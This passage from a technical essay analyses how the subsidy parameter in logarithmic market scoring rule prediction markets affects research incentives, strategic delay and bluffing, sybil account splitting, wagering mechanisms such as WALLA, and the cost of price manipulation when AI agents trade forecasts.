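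The formula can also undervalue useful work. Suppose two clues together determine the answer, but neither is useful alone. An agent that buys only one learns nothing it can trade on, so it earns nothing however large b is. An operator that buys both for $2 can move the price all the way to the truth, and any b above $2.89 covers its cost. The sponsor may therefore fail to get this research if the work has to be divided among strangers, even though a small subsidy is enough when one operator can do all of it.

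### Races and duplicated research

With b at $20 and an opening price of 50%, the sponsor expects to lose at most $13.86, however many agents join. The agents therefore compete for a fixed sum and can waste a lot of effort doing so.

Suppose several operators can run the same $1 reanalysis and would all get the same verdict. With b at $100, whoever trades first expects to earn $5.66 and the others earn nothing. If each has an equal chance of being first, five operators can enter profitably, since each expects to earn $1.13 before the $1 cost. Together they spend $5 on research that only needed to be done once, and the sponsor pays $5.66 for it.

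A lower b discourages the copying but brings back the risk that nobody does the research. When b is $20, the prize is only $1.13, which is enough to cover research by one operator but not by two. If two operators decide at the same moment, neither wants to pay for research if the other does. In the symmetric equilibrium, each does the research with a probability of about 23%, so 59% of the time neither does. The sponsor could make research worthwhile for both by raising b to $35.32, but it would then pay $2 on average for $1 of research. The problem is milder if the operators can wait and see whether the price moves.

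Agents with independent evidence have much less reason to hurry. With a $100 subsidy, the first independent verdict earns $5.66 and the next earns $5.04, whereas a second verdict that copies the first earns nothing. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) summarises earlier theory that agents rush to report information that substitutes for what others know, and delay when the pieces complement each other. It also cites work on financial exchanges where traders' race for speed made the market less liquid. Language-model agents that read the same public documents are probably closer to copies.

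The sponsor can avoid some of this waste by running the $1 reanalysis itself before setting the opening price. This saves the $5.66 and leaves agents no reason to race for it.

### Agents with little money

The calculations so far assume that an agent can afford to move the price all the way to its belief. An agent with B dollars can raise the price from p to at most 1 − (1 − p)e^(−B/b), so when its budget is the limit, a bigger subsidy makes the price reflect less of what the agent knows. With $10, it can move the price from 50% to about 82% when b is $10, but only to 54.8% when b is $100.

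The agent with the "sound" verdict wants to move the price to 67%, which costs 0.405 times b. Its $10 is enough until b reaches $24.66, where it expects a profit of $1.40. If the sponsor raises b to $100, the expected profit rises to $2.73, but the $10 moves the price only to 54.8%. The expected profit can't exceed $3.33 at any b, because $10 buys at most 20 contracts at 50 cents each, and those are worth $13.33 on average. If the research cost $4, no subsidy of this kind would make it worthwhile for this agent.

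If research costs $1 and agents have $10, the sponsor should keep b between about $18 and $25. Even that range is slightly too wide. When b is $19.82, the level at which another verdict becomes worth buying, an agent needs $10.13 to move the price from 67% to 80%, which is more than it has.

Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, explains market accuracy by traders' budgets. In his model, traders with more money gain more from research, so they do more of it, and their larger trades move the price more. A few rich traders can therefore correct a market full of biased ones. In a numerical example, letting traders buy information reduced the average forecast error by 10 percentage points. His market is competitive and has no subsidy, but the link between budget and research is the same as in the $3.33 limit. He adds that weighting opinions by money fails if richer traders start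 out with worse beliefs. A sponsor that admits strangers can't rule this out, or assume that the richest agent came to make an honest profit.

Traders in real replication markets ran into this limit. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) compared Almanis, a public forecasting site, with four sets of markets on whether published studies would replicate. All of them used the LMSR. Almanis set b at 150 points and gave each trader 1,000 points, so moving a price from 50% to 90% took about 241 points, or a quarter of the trader's budget. The replication traders had much smaller budgets relative to b, so their trades moved the price only part of the way to what they believed, which made the prices harder to interpret.

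Giving every new account a budget, as Almanis did, is risky when one operator can open many accounts. Almanis had to exclude participants who opened extra accounts and used trades to move the points into a single account and climb the leaderboard. Requiring a minimum deposit is safer, but it excludes agents that have useful information and no money.

A market can also fail because b is too small for information to be worth trading on. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen and colleagues simulated 40 markets and replaced one part of the design at a time with an ideal version. Ideal liquidity raised their overall measure of market quality by 0.37 when introduced before the other improvements, but not at all when introduced last. Better information raised it by 0.09 when introduced first and 0.33 when introduced last. This is roughly what the floor on b implies, since improving what agents know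 does little if they can't profit from trading on it.

### Three sources of forecast error

Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, worked out how b affects accuracy when traders are cautious and trade repeatedly. They split the gap between the true probability and the market price into three parts that add up exactly:

- Sampling error arises because there are only so many traders and each has a noisy estimate. A larger b doesn't reduce it.
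- Market-maker bias arises because cautious traders stop before they have moved the price all the way to their combined view. It grows in proportion to b when b is small.
- Convergence error arises because the price may not have settled yet. It shrinks with every trade, but more slowly when b is small.

The bias is easy to calculate for a yes/no question. In the model, each trader has a risk tolerance in dollars. A trader with a tolerance of $10 would be roughly indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss that wins $10 or loses $5. The price's log-odds settle at a weighted average of everyone's log-odds, where the market maker counts as one more trader whose forecast is the opening price and whose tolerance is b.

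Suppose ten agents with a risk tolerance of $10 each all believe the probability is 90%, and the market opens at 50%. With b at $100, the market maker has as much weight as all ten agents together, so the price settles at 75%. With b at $20, it settles at 86%, and with b at $10, at 88%. The sponsor could correct for the market maker's effect on the price if it knew how cautious the agents were, but it doesn't know that about strangers.

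By contrast, convergence error is larger when b is small. Each trade is then small, and the price jumps close to the last trader's view. The agents need many rounds to build positions large enough for the price to reflect all their views.

Dudík and colleagues simulated this with ten traders, each with a risk tolerance of 1, betting on a question with five possible outcomes. One outcome had a true probability of 92% and the others 2% each. At every step, a randomly chosen trader made the trade it liked best, and they averaged the results over 20 random sequences. Larger values of b gave less error when they stopped the market early, but smaller values did better as the number of trades grew.

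Their formula implies that, in that simulation, cutting the squared convergence error to a tenth takes about 115 trades when b is 1% of the traders' combined risk tolerance, and about 23 when b is 5%. AI agents can make 115 trades quickly if their operators let them, so a sponsor that expects active agents can probably choose a smaller b than one that depends on people who visit once a week. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) says that high liquidity can instead slow convergence. This can happen when agents have small budgets, because each trade then moves the price only slightly.

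Dudík and colleagues recommend setting b in proportion to the total cash that traders are willing to spend. A sponsor that holds the deposits can estimate this total, and an operator can't inflate it by dividing its money among several accounts. But the rule can set b too low to pay for research. If the agents' combined risk tolerance is $50 and the sponsor keeps b at 20% of that, b is $10, and an agent that buys the $1 verdict expects to earn back only 57 cents. The sponsor then has to raise b and accept more bias, or attract agents with more money.

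The model leaves out two things that matter with AI agents. Its traders never learn from the price, so if two agents each reach 70% from independent evidence, the price settles at 70% or below, when the right answer is 84%. The paper also doesn't analyse correlated beliefs, and sampling error disappears in a large crowd only if the traders' mistakes are independent. Language-model traders have shown correlated errors, which adjusting b won't fix.

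### Who earns the subsidy in real markets

If the theory is right, most of the subsidy should go to the few traders who know something. Bossaerts and colleagues tested part of this with data from the site Almanis, which ran from December 2015 to May 2017 and had 2,770 users. It paid out about $105,000, based on how much traders had increased their points.

The researchers couldn't see who had information, so they looked for people who traded as if they had it. An informed trader should have a definite probability in mind and push the price back when others move it away from where the trader last left it. For each trader in each market, the researchers tested whether the size and direction of a trade depended on how far the price had moved since that trader's previous one. They then checked whether trades by those who passed made prices more accurate. Passing doesn't guarantee this, because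 a stubborn trader with a wrong belief would also pass.

In an average market, about three traders (7.3%) passed. Their trades made prices better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, as measured by the chance that a randomly chosen price from a "yes" market is higher than one from a "no" market. In markets with more than 60 traders, their trades raised that chance by about 0.037, while everyone else's lowered it by about 0.019. The traders who passed made about 29% of the trades.

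The journal version, *Price formation in field prediction markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), adds that the informative traders earned more on average than a theoretical minimum for informed traders, and the others did not. Some of that money came from the uninformed traders. With b at $20, if a mistaken agent pushes the price from 50% down to 30%, the agent with the "sound" verdict expects to earn $5.70 for correcting it, instead of the $1.13 it would expect at 50%. The extra comes from the mistaken agent's stake, not from the sponsor. A market of careful AI agents that stay out when they know nothing would lack this second source of income, so the sponsor would have to pay for all of the research.

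The Almanis data suggest that, on mixed topics, a sponsor has little chance of identifying the informative traders in advance and inviting only them. The person who passed the test most often did so in 64 markets and failed it in 42 others. In the replication markets, where all the questions fell within the traders' own field, a trader who passed in one market tended to be informative in others. A sponsor with a long series of similar questions could therefore learn which agents tend to be informative, provided that the agents keep the same identities.

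The test can miss informed traders because it only measures people who trade at least three times, and informed traders have no reason to trade that often if the price is already accurate. In the replication data, markets with more detected informative traders had less informative prices. The 7.3% is therefore better read as the share of traders who visibly corrected prices than as the share who knew something.

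A working paper on Polymarket, where traders deal with one another and no sponsor runs an LMSR, found a similar concentration. Roberto Gómez-Cram and his co-authors examined 1.72 million accounts, and about 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement towards correct prices, according to the Jerusalem Post. This suggests that a sponsor shouldn't judge its market by the number of agents it attracts, because a few agents that have done different research and can afford to trade on it are worth more than many that haven't.

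### Cheaper AI lowers the floor

Much of what an AI agent spends on research is the cost of running a model, and that cost is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The lowest cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year.

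If the $1 cost of the reanalysis is all computing, a 13-fold fall in computing costs brings it to 7.7 cents after a year. The minimum b then drops to $1.36 and the worst-case loss to 94 cents. With a fivefold fall, they drop to $3.53 and $2.45. But if half of the dollar pays for access to data, and that price doesn't change, even the 13-fold fall only lowers the minimum b to $9.51 and the worst-case loss to $6.59.

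The average rate may also overstate how fast costs fall for a particular task. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. A reader commenting on their article argues that the cost of finished work should fall more slowly, because it includes retries, checking and human approval. This applies to forecasting research, where an operator must check that its agent found the failed pilot study and didn't invent it.

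Cheaper computing also changes which research is worth buying. Once the sponsor can run the reanalysis itself for a few cents, strangers are more likely to be selling unpublished data or specialist knowledge, and there is no particular reason to expect the cost of those to fall 13-fold a year.

The sponsor may still want to keep b above the research floor, because a low b makes the price cheap to move for manipulators as well as honest agents. Moving the price from 50% to 90% takes a stake of $28.42 when b is $17.66, but only $2.19 when b is $1.36.

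## Keeping agents truthful when they can wait or mislead

A large enough b makes it profitable for an agent to gather information. The sponsor also wants the agent to move the price to reflect that information accurately and without delay, but the logarithmic rule guarantees this only for an agent's last trade.

Suppose one agent trades, another replies, and the first agent trades again. The first agent's second payment depends on how much it improves on the reply, and it can influence that reply because the other agent will draw inferences from its first trade. The worse the reply, the more the first agent earns by replacing it, so it may be worth losing money on the first trade to mislead the other agent. An agent on its last turn has no later reply to influence, so honesty is its best strategy, as Gao, Zhang and Chen point out in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (2013).

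### A market with three turns

Suppose two operators, Alice and Bob (the names Gao and colleagues give their players), have agents that trade in the replication market in the order Alice, Bob, Alice, with b at $100 and an opening price of 50%. Alice knows whether the original data are clean, and Bob knows whether the effect appears in other populations. Each fact is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and neither reveals anything about the other. The study has a 90% chance of replicating if both facts are favourable, 50% if only one is, and 10% if neither is. Someone who knows that one fact is favourable but doesn't know the other should therefore forecast 70%.

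Suppose Alice's fact is favourable. If she honestly moves the price to 70%, she expects to earn $8.23. Bob can then combine her fact with his own and move the price to 90% or 50%, which leaves her nothing to add.

If Alice does nothing on her first turn, Bob reveals his fact by moving the price to 70% or 30%. She then corrects 70% to 90%, or 30% to 50%, and expects to earn $10.17.

If Bob trusts her, Alice can earn much more by lying. She pushes the price down to 30%, as if her fact were unfavourable, at an expected loss of $25.66. Bob then moves it to 50% if his own fact is favourable and to 10% if it isn't, when the correct probabilities are 90% and 50%. Alice corrects the price and gains $43.94 on average, for an expected net profit of $18.28. The sponsor pays an average of $18.40 for the two facts whatever Alice does, so Bob is left with about 12 cents, and he would have done better to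 stay out if his research cost more than that.

Lying doesn't always pay, however. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob have each bought an independent $1 verdict on the original data, right two times in three, and that Alice's is "sound". Her expected profits in the two cases are:

| What Alice does on her first turn | Two separate facts | Two verdicts on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | $8.23 | $5.66 |
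| Waits for Bob | $10.17 | $5.04 |
| Pretends to know the opposite, and Bob believes her | $18.28 | $3.18 |

With the verdicts, Alice should report honestly at once, even if Bob would believe anything. The verdicts are partial substitutes: together they are worth $10.71, less than twice the $5.66 that one is worth alone, so whoever trades first takes the larger share. The separate facts are complements. One is worth $8.23 alone and both are worth $18.40, more than twice as much, so whoever trades last takes the larger share.

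### When agents hurry and when they wait

The theory of these games makes strong assumptions. Agents trade in an LMSR, in a fixed order that everyone knows, and care only about expected profit. They start with the same probabilities for every combination of private information and outcome, and they update on one another's trades by Bayes' rule. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, given beliefs consistent with all the agents' strategies.

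*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov, Sami and co-authors, 2010), which Gao and colleagues summarise, shows that agents reveal everything they know at their first opportunity if their information is independent once the outcome is fixed, as with the two verdicts. This holds in every equilibrium, whether or not the number of turns is limited. The paper also shows that early honesty is not an equilibrium when the agents' information is independent to begin with, as with the two separate facts.

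Gao and colleagues worked out what agents do instead when the number of turns is limited. In the three-turn game, Alice has to leave the price at 50% until her last turn. Lying no longer works because Bob doesn't assume her price is honest. In the equilibrium they construct, he starts from her price and multiplies or divides the odds by 7/3, depending on his own fact, while keeping the price within the range the two facts allow. Alice then expects to earn $8.88 whether she opens at 70% or 30%, and $10.17 if she waits.

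With more agents, the delays add up. If the agents are ordered by their last turns, each one after the first reveals nothing until the one before it has finished trading. In the slowest equilibrium, every agent waits for its own last turn. The authors expect similar behaviour when agents choose when to trade. With 20 agents and 1,000 trading slots, the agents would reveal nothing in the first 980 slots.

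Most real information fits neither pattern exactly, because agents share some sources and not others. For this mixed case, Gao and colleagues analysed only the three-turn game in which Alice has one of two possible signals. They show that in any equilibrium she reports honestly, waits, or sometimes lies about one of the signals, but they don't prove that an equilibrium always exists. AI agents that all read the same public documents probably have reason to report early, but the sponsor most wants to attract agents with different private data, who may have reason to wait.

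In the equilibria that Gao and colleagues derive for independent information, the closing price still reflects everything the agents know, and the sponsor pays no more for it. Delay therefore matters most to a sponsor that uses the forecast before the market closes. Such a sponsor should close the market when it has to decide.

The sponsor can also make waiting less profitable by reducing the market's depth over time without changing the price, as in the withdrawal schedule of Moallemi and colleagues. If b falls from $100 to $75 after Alice's first turn, she earns $7.63 by waiting, $7.29 by lying to a trusting Bob, and $8.23 by being honest, so honesty is her best option. But the cut also reduces Bob's reward by a quarter, which might make his research unprofitable. The sponsor also has to make the cut between Alice's move and Bob's reply, which it can't do when agents trade every few seconds.

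### Questions on which the price can get stuck

In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012), Michael Ostrovsky asked whether the price eventually reaches the right value if strategic agents can keep trading indefinitely. He found that this depends on whether the contract is separable, which is a property of both the contract and how information is divided among the agents.

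A contract is not separable if, for some shared starting belief, all agents using only their own information would value it at the same single amount in every situation that might arise, even though their pooled information would give a different value in at least one. The price can then stay at that amount because no agent sees a reason to trade.

For example, suppose two laboratories are each repeating a study, and a contract pays $1 if they get the same result. One agent knows the first laboratory's result and another knows the second's. If each replication had an independent 50% chance of success, each agent values the contract at 50 cents whichever result it knows, so the price never moves even though the agents together know the answer. The sponsor can avoid this by running a market on each laboratory's result, or one market on all four combinations of results.

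Alice's and Bob's facts can't cause this problem. Each favourable fact adds 40 percentage points to the probability of replication, so the contract is worth 10 cents plus 40 cents for each favourable fact. If Alice and Bob each learned nothing about that value from their own fact, neither fact would be correlated with the value, and the value would have to be constant.

Ostrovsky proved that the price of a separable contract converges, with probability 1, to the value implied by the agents' combined information. This holds in every equilibrium, even though agents can lie and delay. The theorem gives no convergence time, and it assumes risk-neutral agents. Gao and colleagues also noted in 2013 that nobody had shown that these open-ended markets always have an equilibrium.

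The result also depends on agents having precise beliefs. In *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2023) consider traders who have imprecise probabilities and dislike that uncertainty. They show that separable contracts can then fail to combine the traders' information, and that an uninformed market maker's opening price can affect how much of it the market reveals. Their laboratory experiment agreed with the theory. They also define a stricter condition, strong separability, that avoids both problems. An AI agent told to trade only when it is sure of a profit might behave like these traders, in which case the sponsor's choice of opening price could affect the closing forecast as well as the cost.

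### What people did in the laboratory

In *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Jian and Sami (2012) ran an experiment with people to test the predictions about lying and waiting. They compared markets in which participants' information was complementary with markets in which it wasn't, and trading in a fixed order with trading at any time. They also compared two versions of the market scoring rule, one in which people reported probabilities and one in which they traded contracts.

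When people traded in a fixed order, complementary information reached the price more slowly and people delayed more, as the theory predicts. They did not bluff more, although the theory at the time predicted they would. When people could trade at any time, the predictions failed. Reporting probabilities and trading contracts worked about equally well.

The lack of extra bluffing makes sense given what Gao and colleagues proved a year later. If Bob is sceptical, lying is less profitable for Alice than waiting, so she should delay if she understands the game.

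Markets in which people traded in a fixed order were more accurate than those in which they traded freely, and this is the most useful finding for a sponsor. A sponsor could go further and give each agent exactly one turn, which would make honesty the best strategy for any agent with no outside interest in the price. However, an operator with two accounts would still get two turns, and an agent with an early turn couldn't respond to later news.

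### Taking one report and one stake

The sponsor can remove the question of timing by collecting sealed reports and paying the agents after resolution. In a wagering mechanism, each agent submits a probability and a stake, which is the most it can lose. Nicolas Lambert and his co-authors introduced the best-known version, the weighted-score mechanism, in 2008. Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, give the payout rule as

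profit of agent i = m_i × (s_i − s̄),

where m_i is the agent's stake and s_i is its score. The last term, s̄, is the average score of all the agents, including agent i, weighted by their stakes. The score comes from a strictly proper rule with values between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score in the form 1 − (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0.

Suppose three agents stake $10 each on the replication question:

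| Report | Profit if the study replicates | Profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$1.33 | +$2.67 |
| 70% | +$0.27 | +$0.27 |
| 90% | +$1.07 | −$2.93 |

The profits in each column add up to zero, so the sponsor pays nothing. Cummings and colleagues list seven properties of the mechanism:

- Budget balance: the organiser neither gains nor loses money.
- Anonymity: payments don't depend on who the agents are.
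- Truthfulness: an agent's own belief is the report with the highest expected profit.
- Individual rationality: an agent never expects to lose by taking part, judged by its own belief.
- Normality: if one agent changes its report and raises its expected profit, no other agent's expected profit rises.
- Monotonicity: a larger stake increases an agent's expected gain or loss.
- Sybilproofness: operators gain nothing by splitting or merging accounts.

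Formally, a mechanism is sybilproof if, when a group of accounts submits the same report, redividing the group's total stake among them changes neither the group's total profit nor the profit of any account outside it, whatever the outcome. The owners may divide the stake in any way, including putting all of it into one account.

The weighted-score mechanism passes this test because s̄ depends only on how much money is staked on each report. The group's total profit is its combined stake times the difference between its score and s̄, however many accounts share the stake. The definition doesn't cover accounts that submit different reports, but an operator has no reason to vary them under this rule. With the stakes fixed, the operator's total profit rises with each account's score, and an honest report maximizes each account's expected score.

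According to Cummings and colleagues, Lambert's group proved that no other deterministic mechanism combines budget balance, anonymity, truthfulness, normality and sybilproofness. A sponsor that wants a different deterministic mechanism must therefore give up at least one of these properties.

It has good reasons to want something different. Without a subsidy, the no-trade problem returns. The agent that reported 70% in the table also made 27 cents whatever happened, without knowing anything about the study. An agent that can guess the average of the other reports, here 70%, can make a sure profit like this on every question.

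Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, describe two further drawbacks. An agent that expects to beat the average should stake as much as the rules allow, and one that doesn't should stake nothing. The stakes are therefore a poor measure of how much each agent knows.

The mechanism's truthfulness also assumes that agents wouldn't change their beliefs if they saw the other reports. An agent's own score is part of s̄, so the reward for a better score depends on how much the others have staked. In an extreme case, the other agents might know the outcome and stake $10 in total if the study will replicate but $90 if it won't. An agent that stakes $10 and believes the probability of replication is 50% would then do best to report about 36%, because its score affects its payoff more when the others have staked $90.

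*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) adds a buyer who pays for improvements on its own forecast. Agents that score better than the buyer share this payment in proportion to stake times score, on top of their winnings or losses from the weighted-score rule. The mechanism is still sybilproof but only "conditionally truthful", meaning that agents are honest if they lack the information or influence to exploit it.

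Suppose a buyer forecasts a 50% chance that a study will replicate and pays $10 if the agents improve on that forecast. Two agents stake $10 each. One believes the probability is 70% and knows that the other will report 70%. With Brier scores, its best report is about 78%. It gets a share of the buyer's $10 only if the study replicates, so that part of the payment rewards exaggeration.

### WALLA, a version for language models

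Luo and colleagues propose a mechanism called WALLA that keeps agents truthful even if they would change their beliefs on seeing other reports. It pays

profit of agent i = w_i × (s_i − baseline − c × w_i),

where w_i is the agent's stake, s_i is its score, and c is a number set by the sponsor. The baseline depends only on the other agents' reports and stakes. The last term works as a tax on large stakes.

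Honesty is each agent's best strategy whatever the other agents do, because an agent's report affects its payment only through s_i, a strictly proper score. If an agent learns something from the others and changes its belief, its best report is the new belief.

The tax gives each agent a definite best stake. An agent that expects to beat the baseline by A should stake A/(2c), for an expected profit of A²/(4c). An agent that expects no advantage should stake nothing. The sponsor can then weight the reports by stake, so agents that expect a larger advantage count for more.

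The baseline has two versions. WALLA I uses the stake-weighted average of the other agents' scores, and WALLA II uses the score of their stake-weighted average prediction. If the others report 50% and 90% with equal stakes, an agent that reports 70% beats the WALLA I baseline by 0.04 whatever happens, so it can still make a small riskless profit. In WALLA II it only ties, because the baseline is the score of a 70% forecast.

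WALLA II loses normality in exchange, so one agent's correction can raise another agent's expected profit. If two agents make opposite mistakes, their average may be close to the truth. When one of them corrects its mistake, the average can get worse, and a third agent's expected profit then rises.

WALLA isn't budget balanced. Leaving each agent out of its own baseline increases the payments, and the tax recovers only some of the money. Luo and colleagues show that the sponsor's loss is at most R × w − c × w², where R is the range of the score and w is the largest stake. This expression is greatest when w is R/(2c), which makes the worst-case loss

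R²/(4c),

however many agents take part and however much they stake. With a score between 0 and 1 and c at 0.1, the cap is $2.50.

WALLA needs a much larger reserve than an LMSR if the sponsor wants to pay for small improvements. To match the $69.31 cap of an LMSR with b at $100, the sponsor would set c at about 0.0036. Suppose the agent whose $1 verdict moves its estimate from 50% to 67% faces rivals that all report 50%. Its expected Brier advantage is only 0.028, so it expects to earn about 5 cents, compared with $5.66 in the LMSR. To cover the $1 cost, WALLA would need a cap of $1,296, compared with $12.24 for the LMSR. The sponsor would rarely lose anything close to $1,296, but it would have to set that much aside.

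Sealed reports also prevent agents from building on one another's evidence. Two reports of 70% average to 70%, even if the evidence behind them is independent and the correct combined forecast is 84%.

### Results with language models

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA on four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They left the models' predictions unchanged and trained a small network for each model to set its stake based on the model's internal state and past payments. The table compares the accuracy of the combined answers with that of a simple average and that of a central system that had access to every model's internals.

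| Test | Simple average | WALLA I | Central system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical questions, four copies of one model, one of which sees the relevant abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Biomedical questions, four different models, one with the relevant abstract and one with an irrelevant one | 74.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Medical exam questions, four different models | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| General knowledge questions, four different models | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

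The stakes were most useful when one copy had information that the others lacked. The copies without the abstract learned to stake almost nothing. On the general knowledge questions, the best single model scored 87.2%, slightly better than WALLA.

An artificial forecasting test shows why stakes can be more useful than stated confidence. The evidence in the test often moved the correct probability closer to 50%, so the informed copy stated less confidence than the uninformed ones. With four copies, weighting forecasts by confidence gave an average KL divergence from the right answer of 0.61, compared with 0.26 for a simple average and 0.02 for WALLA. With 12 copies, WALLA's error rose to 0.13, compared with 0.49 for the simple average.

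These experiments show that models can learn to recognize when they have an advantage. They don't test whether models would misreport for profit, because the models had no way to earn more by changing their predictions. On the general knowledge questions, all four models lost money on average, although for two the loss was within the margin of error. A real operator would presumably withdraw an agent that kept losing money.

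### Splitting a stake in WALLA

The tax on large stakes gives operators a reason to open more accounts. Suppose an agent's rivals stake $10 in total, its expected advantage over them is 0.2, and c is 0.1. Its best stake with one account is $1, for an expected profit of 1 × (0.2 − 0.1), or 10 cents.

Suppose the operator opens a second account, submits the same report from both, and stakes 50 cents on each. Each account's baseline now includes the other, which reduces its advantage to 0.2 × 10/10.5, or about 0.190, but the tax term falls to 0.05 for each account. The operator can expect to earn 2 × 0.5 × (0.190 − 0.05), or about 14 cents, from the two accounts together. The total stake, the report and the operator's knowledge haven't changed, so WALLA I is not sybilproof. In WALLA II, the same split raises the expected profit to about 13 cents.

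The operator can earn even more if it also raises its total stake. If the rivals don't react, its best results in WALLA I are:

| Accounts | Best total stake | Expected profit | Operator's weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.10 | 9% |
| 2 | $1.70 | $0.17 | 15% |
| 10 | $4.85 | $0.44 | 33% |
| 100 | $15.53 | $0.98 | 61% |

The sponsor's worst-case loss is still $2.50, because the proof holds for any number of accounts and any stakes. But the stakes no longer measure what each operator knows. An operator with 100 accounts gets 61% of the weight for an advantage that would give it 9% with one account. This may improve the forecast if the advantage is real, but an overconfident operator would gain the same influence.

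Luo and colleagues don't discuss split stakes or multiple identities, and sybilproofness isn't among the properties they set out to satisfy. The weakness comes from the same tax that makes stakes informative. Because the tax rises with the square of the stake, an agent stops at a definite amount, but it can also lower its tax by splitting one large stake into two small ones. A tax proportional to the stake would remove this saving but bring back the all-or-nothing stakes of the weighted-score mechanism.

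A fixed fee of 7 cents per account would be just enough to stop the splitting in this example. It would also take 70% of what an honest operator with one account expects to earn.

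## What it costs to push the price for an outside gain

Unlike agents that wait or bluff to make more money inside the market, a manipulator is willing to lose money there because its operator gains from the price itself. Suppose the funder uses the market's forecasts to award grants, and a rival laboratory will receive $1,000 if the price of "will replicate" is 50% or lower when the funder reads it. The price is already at 90%, the level the evidence justifies. The rival's agent has to push it down to 50% and keep it there until the funder looks.

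### The cost of a single push

With b at $100, the agent has to spend $58.78 on "will not replicate". It loses this stake if the study replicates and makes a profit of $160.94 if it doesn't, so its expected loss is 0.9 × $58.78 − 0.1 × $160.94, or $36.81. In general, the expected loss is b times the KL divergence of the justified price from the false one. An honest agent that moves the price back expects to earn the same amount at the attacker's expense. The sponsor pays nothing extra, because the price has returned to where it was.

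If the funder still hasn't read the price, the attacker has to push again and lose another $36.81 on average. A gain of $1,000 would cover the expected losses from at most 27 pushes.

The attack costs just as much if the price never reached 90%. Suppose only the rival's agent has seen the evidence, and the market is still at its opening price of 50%. The agent can win the grant by doing nothing, but it gives up the $36.81 it could expect to earn by reporting honestly.

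### How large b has to be

To deter an attacker that needs only one push, the sponsor has to make the expected loss larger than the outside gain, G:

b > G / (KL divergence of the justified price from the false one).

For subsidy alone to deter an attack worth $1,000 to the rival, b must exceed about $2,717. If the market opened at 50%, the sponsor's worst-case loss is then about $1,883. Its average loss is about $1,000, the same as the rival's gain, because the sponsor pays honest agents as much for moving the price from 50% to 90% as the rival would lose by moving it back.

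The answer depends heavily on how far the attacker has to move the price from 90%:

| False price the attacker needs | Its expected loss at b = $100 | b needed to deter a $1,000 gain | Worst-case loss, if the market opened at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $1.09 | $91,776 | $63,614 |
| 70% | $11.63 | $8,597 | $5,959 |
| 50% | $36.81 | $2,717 | $1,883 |
| 10% | $175.78 | $569 | $394 |

Small pushes cost very little, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance the price moves. Suppose a funder renews grants only when the price is above 85%, and the justified price is 90%. The rival can get the renewal refused by pushing the price down to 85%, which costs $1.09, and no sensible subsidy will prevent it.

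The funder would do better to vary the size of the grant with the price. Suppose each percentage point the rival takes off the forecast is worth $1 to it. The rival's best push then moves the price from 90% to about 68% if b is $100, but only to 89% if b is $979. The sponsor can't remove all the distortion this way, but an error of one point probably doesn't matter.

### Attackers that the rule misjudges

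The rule assumes that an attacker correctly weighs its gain against its loss, but an attacker estimates the loss from its own belief, which may be wrong. If the rival's agent mistakenly thinks the study has only a 60% chance of replicating, it expects to make about $29 by pushing the price from 90% to 50%. It would expect to make only $2.01 more by stopping at 60%, so the sponsor would need a b of about $49,700 to keep it from going on to 50% for the $1,000. The agent will actually lose $36.81 on average, but it will learn this too late to help the funder. An agent that trades with free credits from the sponsor has even less reason to care about losses.

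The sponsor also has to know G, which may grow. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that the more accurate people think a market's forecasts are, the more a rich partisan gains by manipulating them. If a funder sets b for a $1,000 grant and later uses the forecasts to decide $50,000 grants, the subsidy will be too small.

Assuming that one push is enough, on the other hand, overstates the b needed. If honest agents reliably undo every push, a much smaller b will do.

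### How a manipulator can improve the forecast

When a manipulator pushes the price away from the right value, anyone who can tell that it is wrong can profit by trading against the manipulator. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) shows that this opportunity can make prices more accurate than they would be without the manipulator.

They adapt a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. An informed trader and some uninformed "noise" traders submit orders together. A market maker sees only the total and sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's value. Noise hides the informed trader's order, so the informed trader can trade more when there is more noise. In Kyle's basic model, doubling the noise doubles the informed trader's order and expected profit but leaves the price's accuracy unchanged.

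Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator that wants the price to be close to a target and loses utility in proportion to the square of the gap between them. The other traders know the average target but not the actual one. They allow for the average push, so it doesn't affect prices. The unpredictable part of the push acts as noise, which raises the profit from being informed. Traders in this model can choose how much research to do, so they do more of it, and the average price can become more accurate.

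An LMSR doesn't discount suspicious orders, so the other agents have to do it. Suppose a buyer pushes the price from 50% to 80%. The other agents think the buyer is equally likely to have had evidence for 80% or to have had no evidence and just wanted a high price, so they move the price to 65%. With b at $100, an agent that can find out which explanation is right then expects to earn $5.07 by moving the price to 80% or back to 50%. If everyone were certain that the buyer was honest, no agent would expect to profit from investigating.

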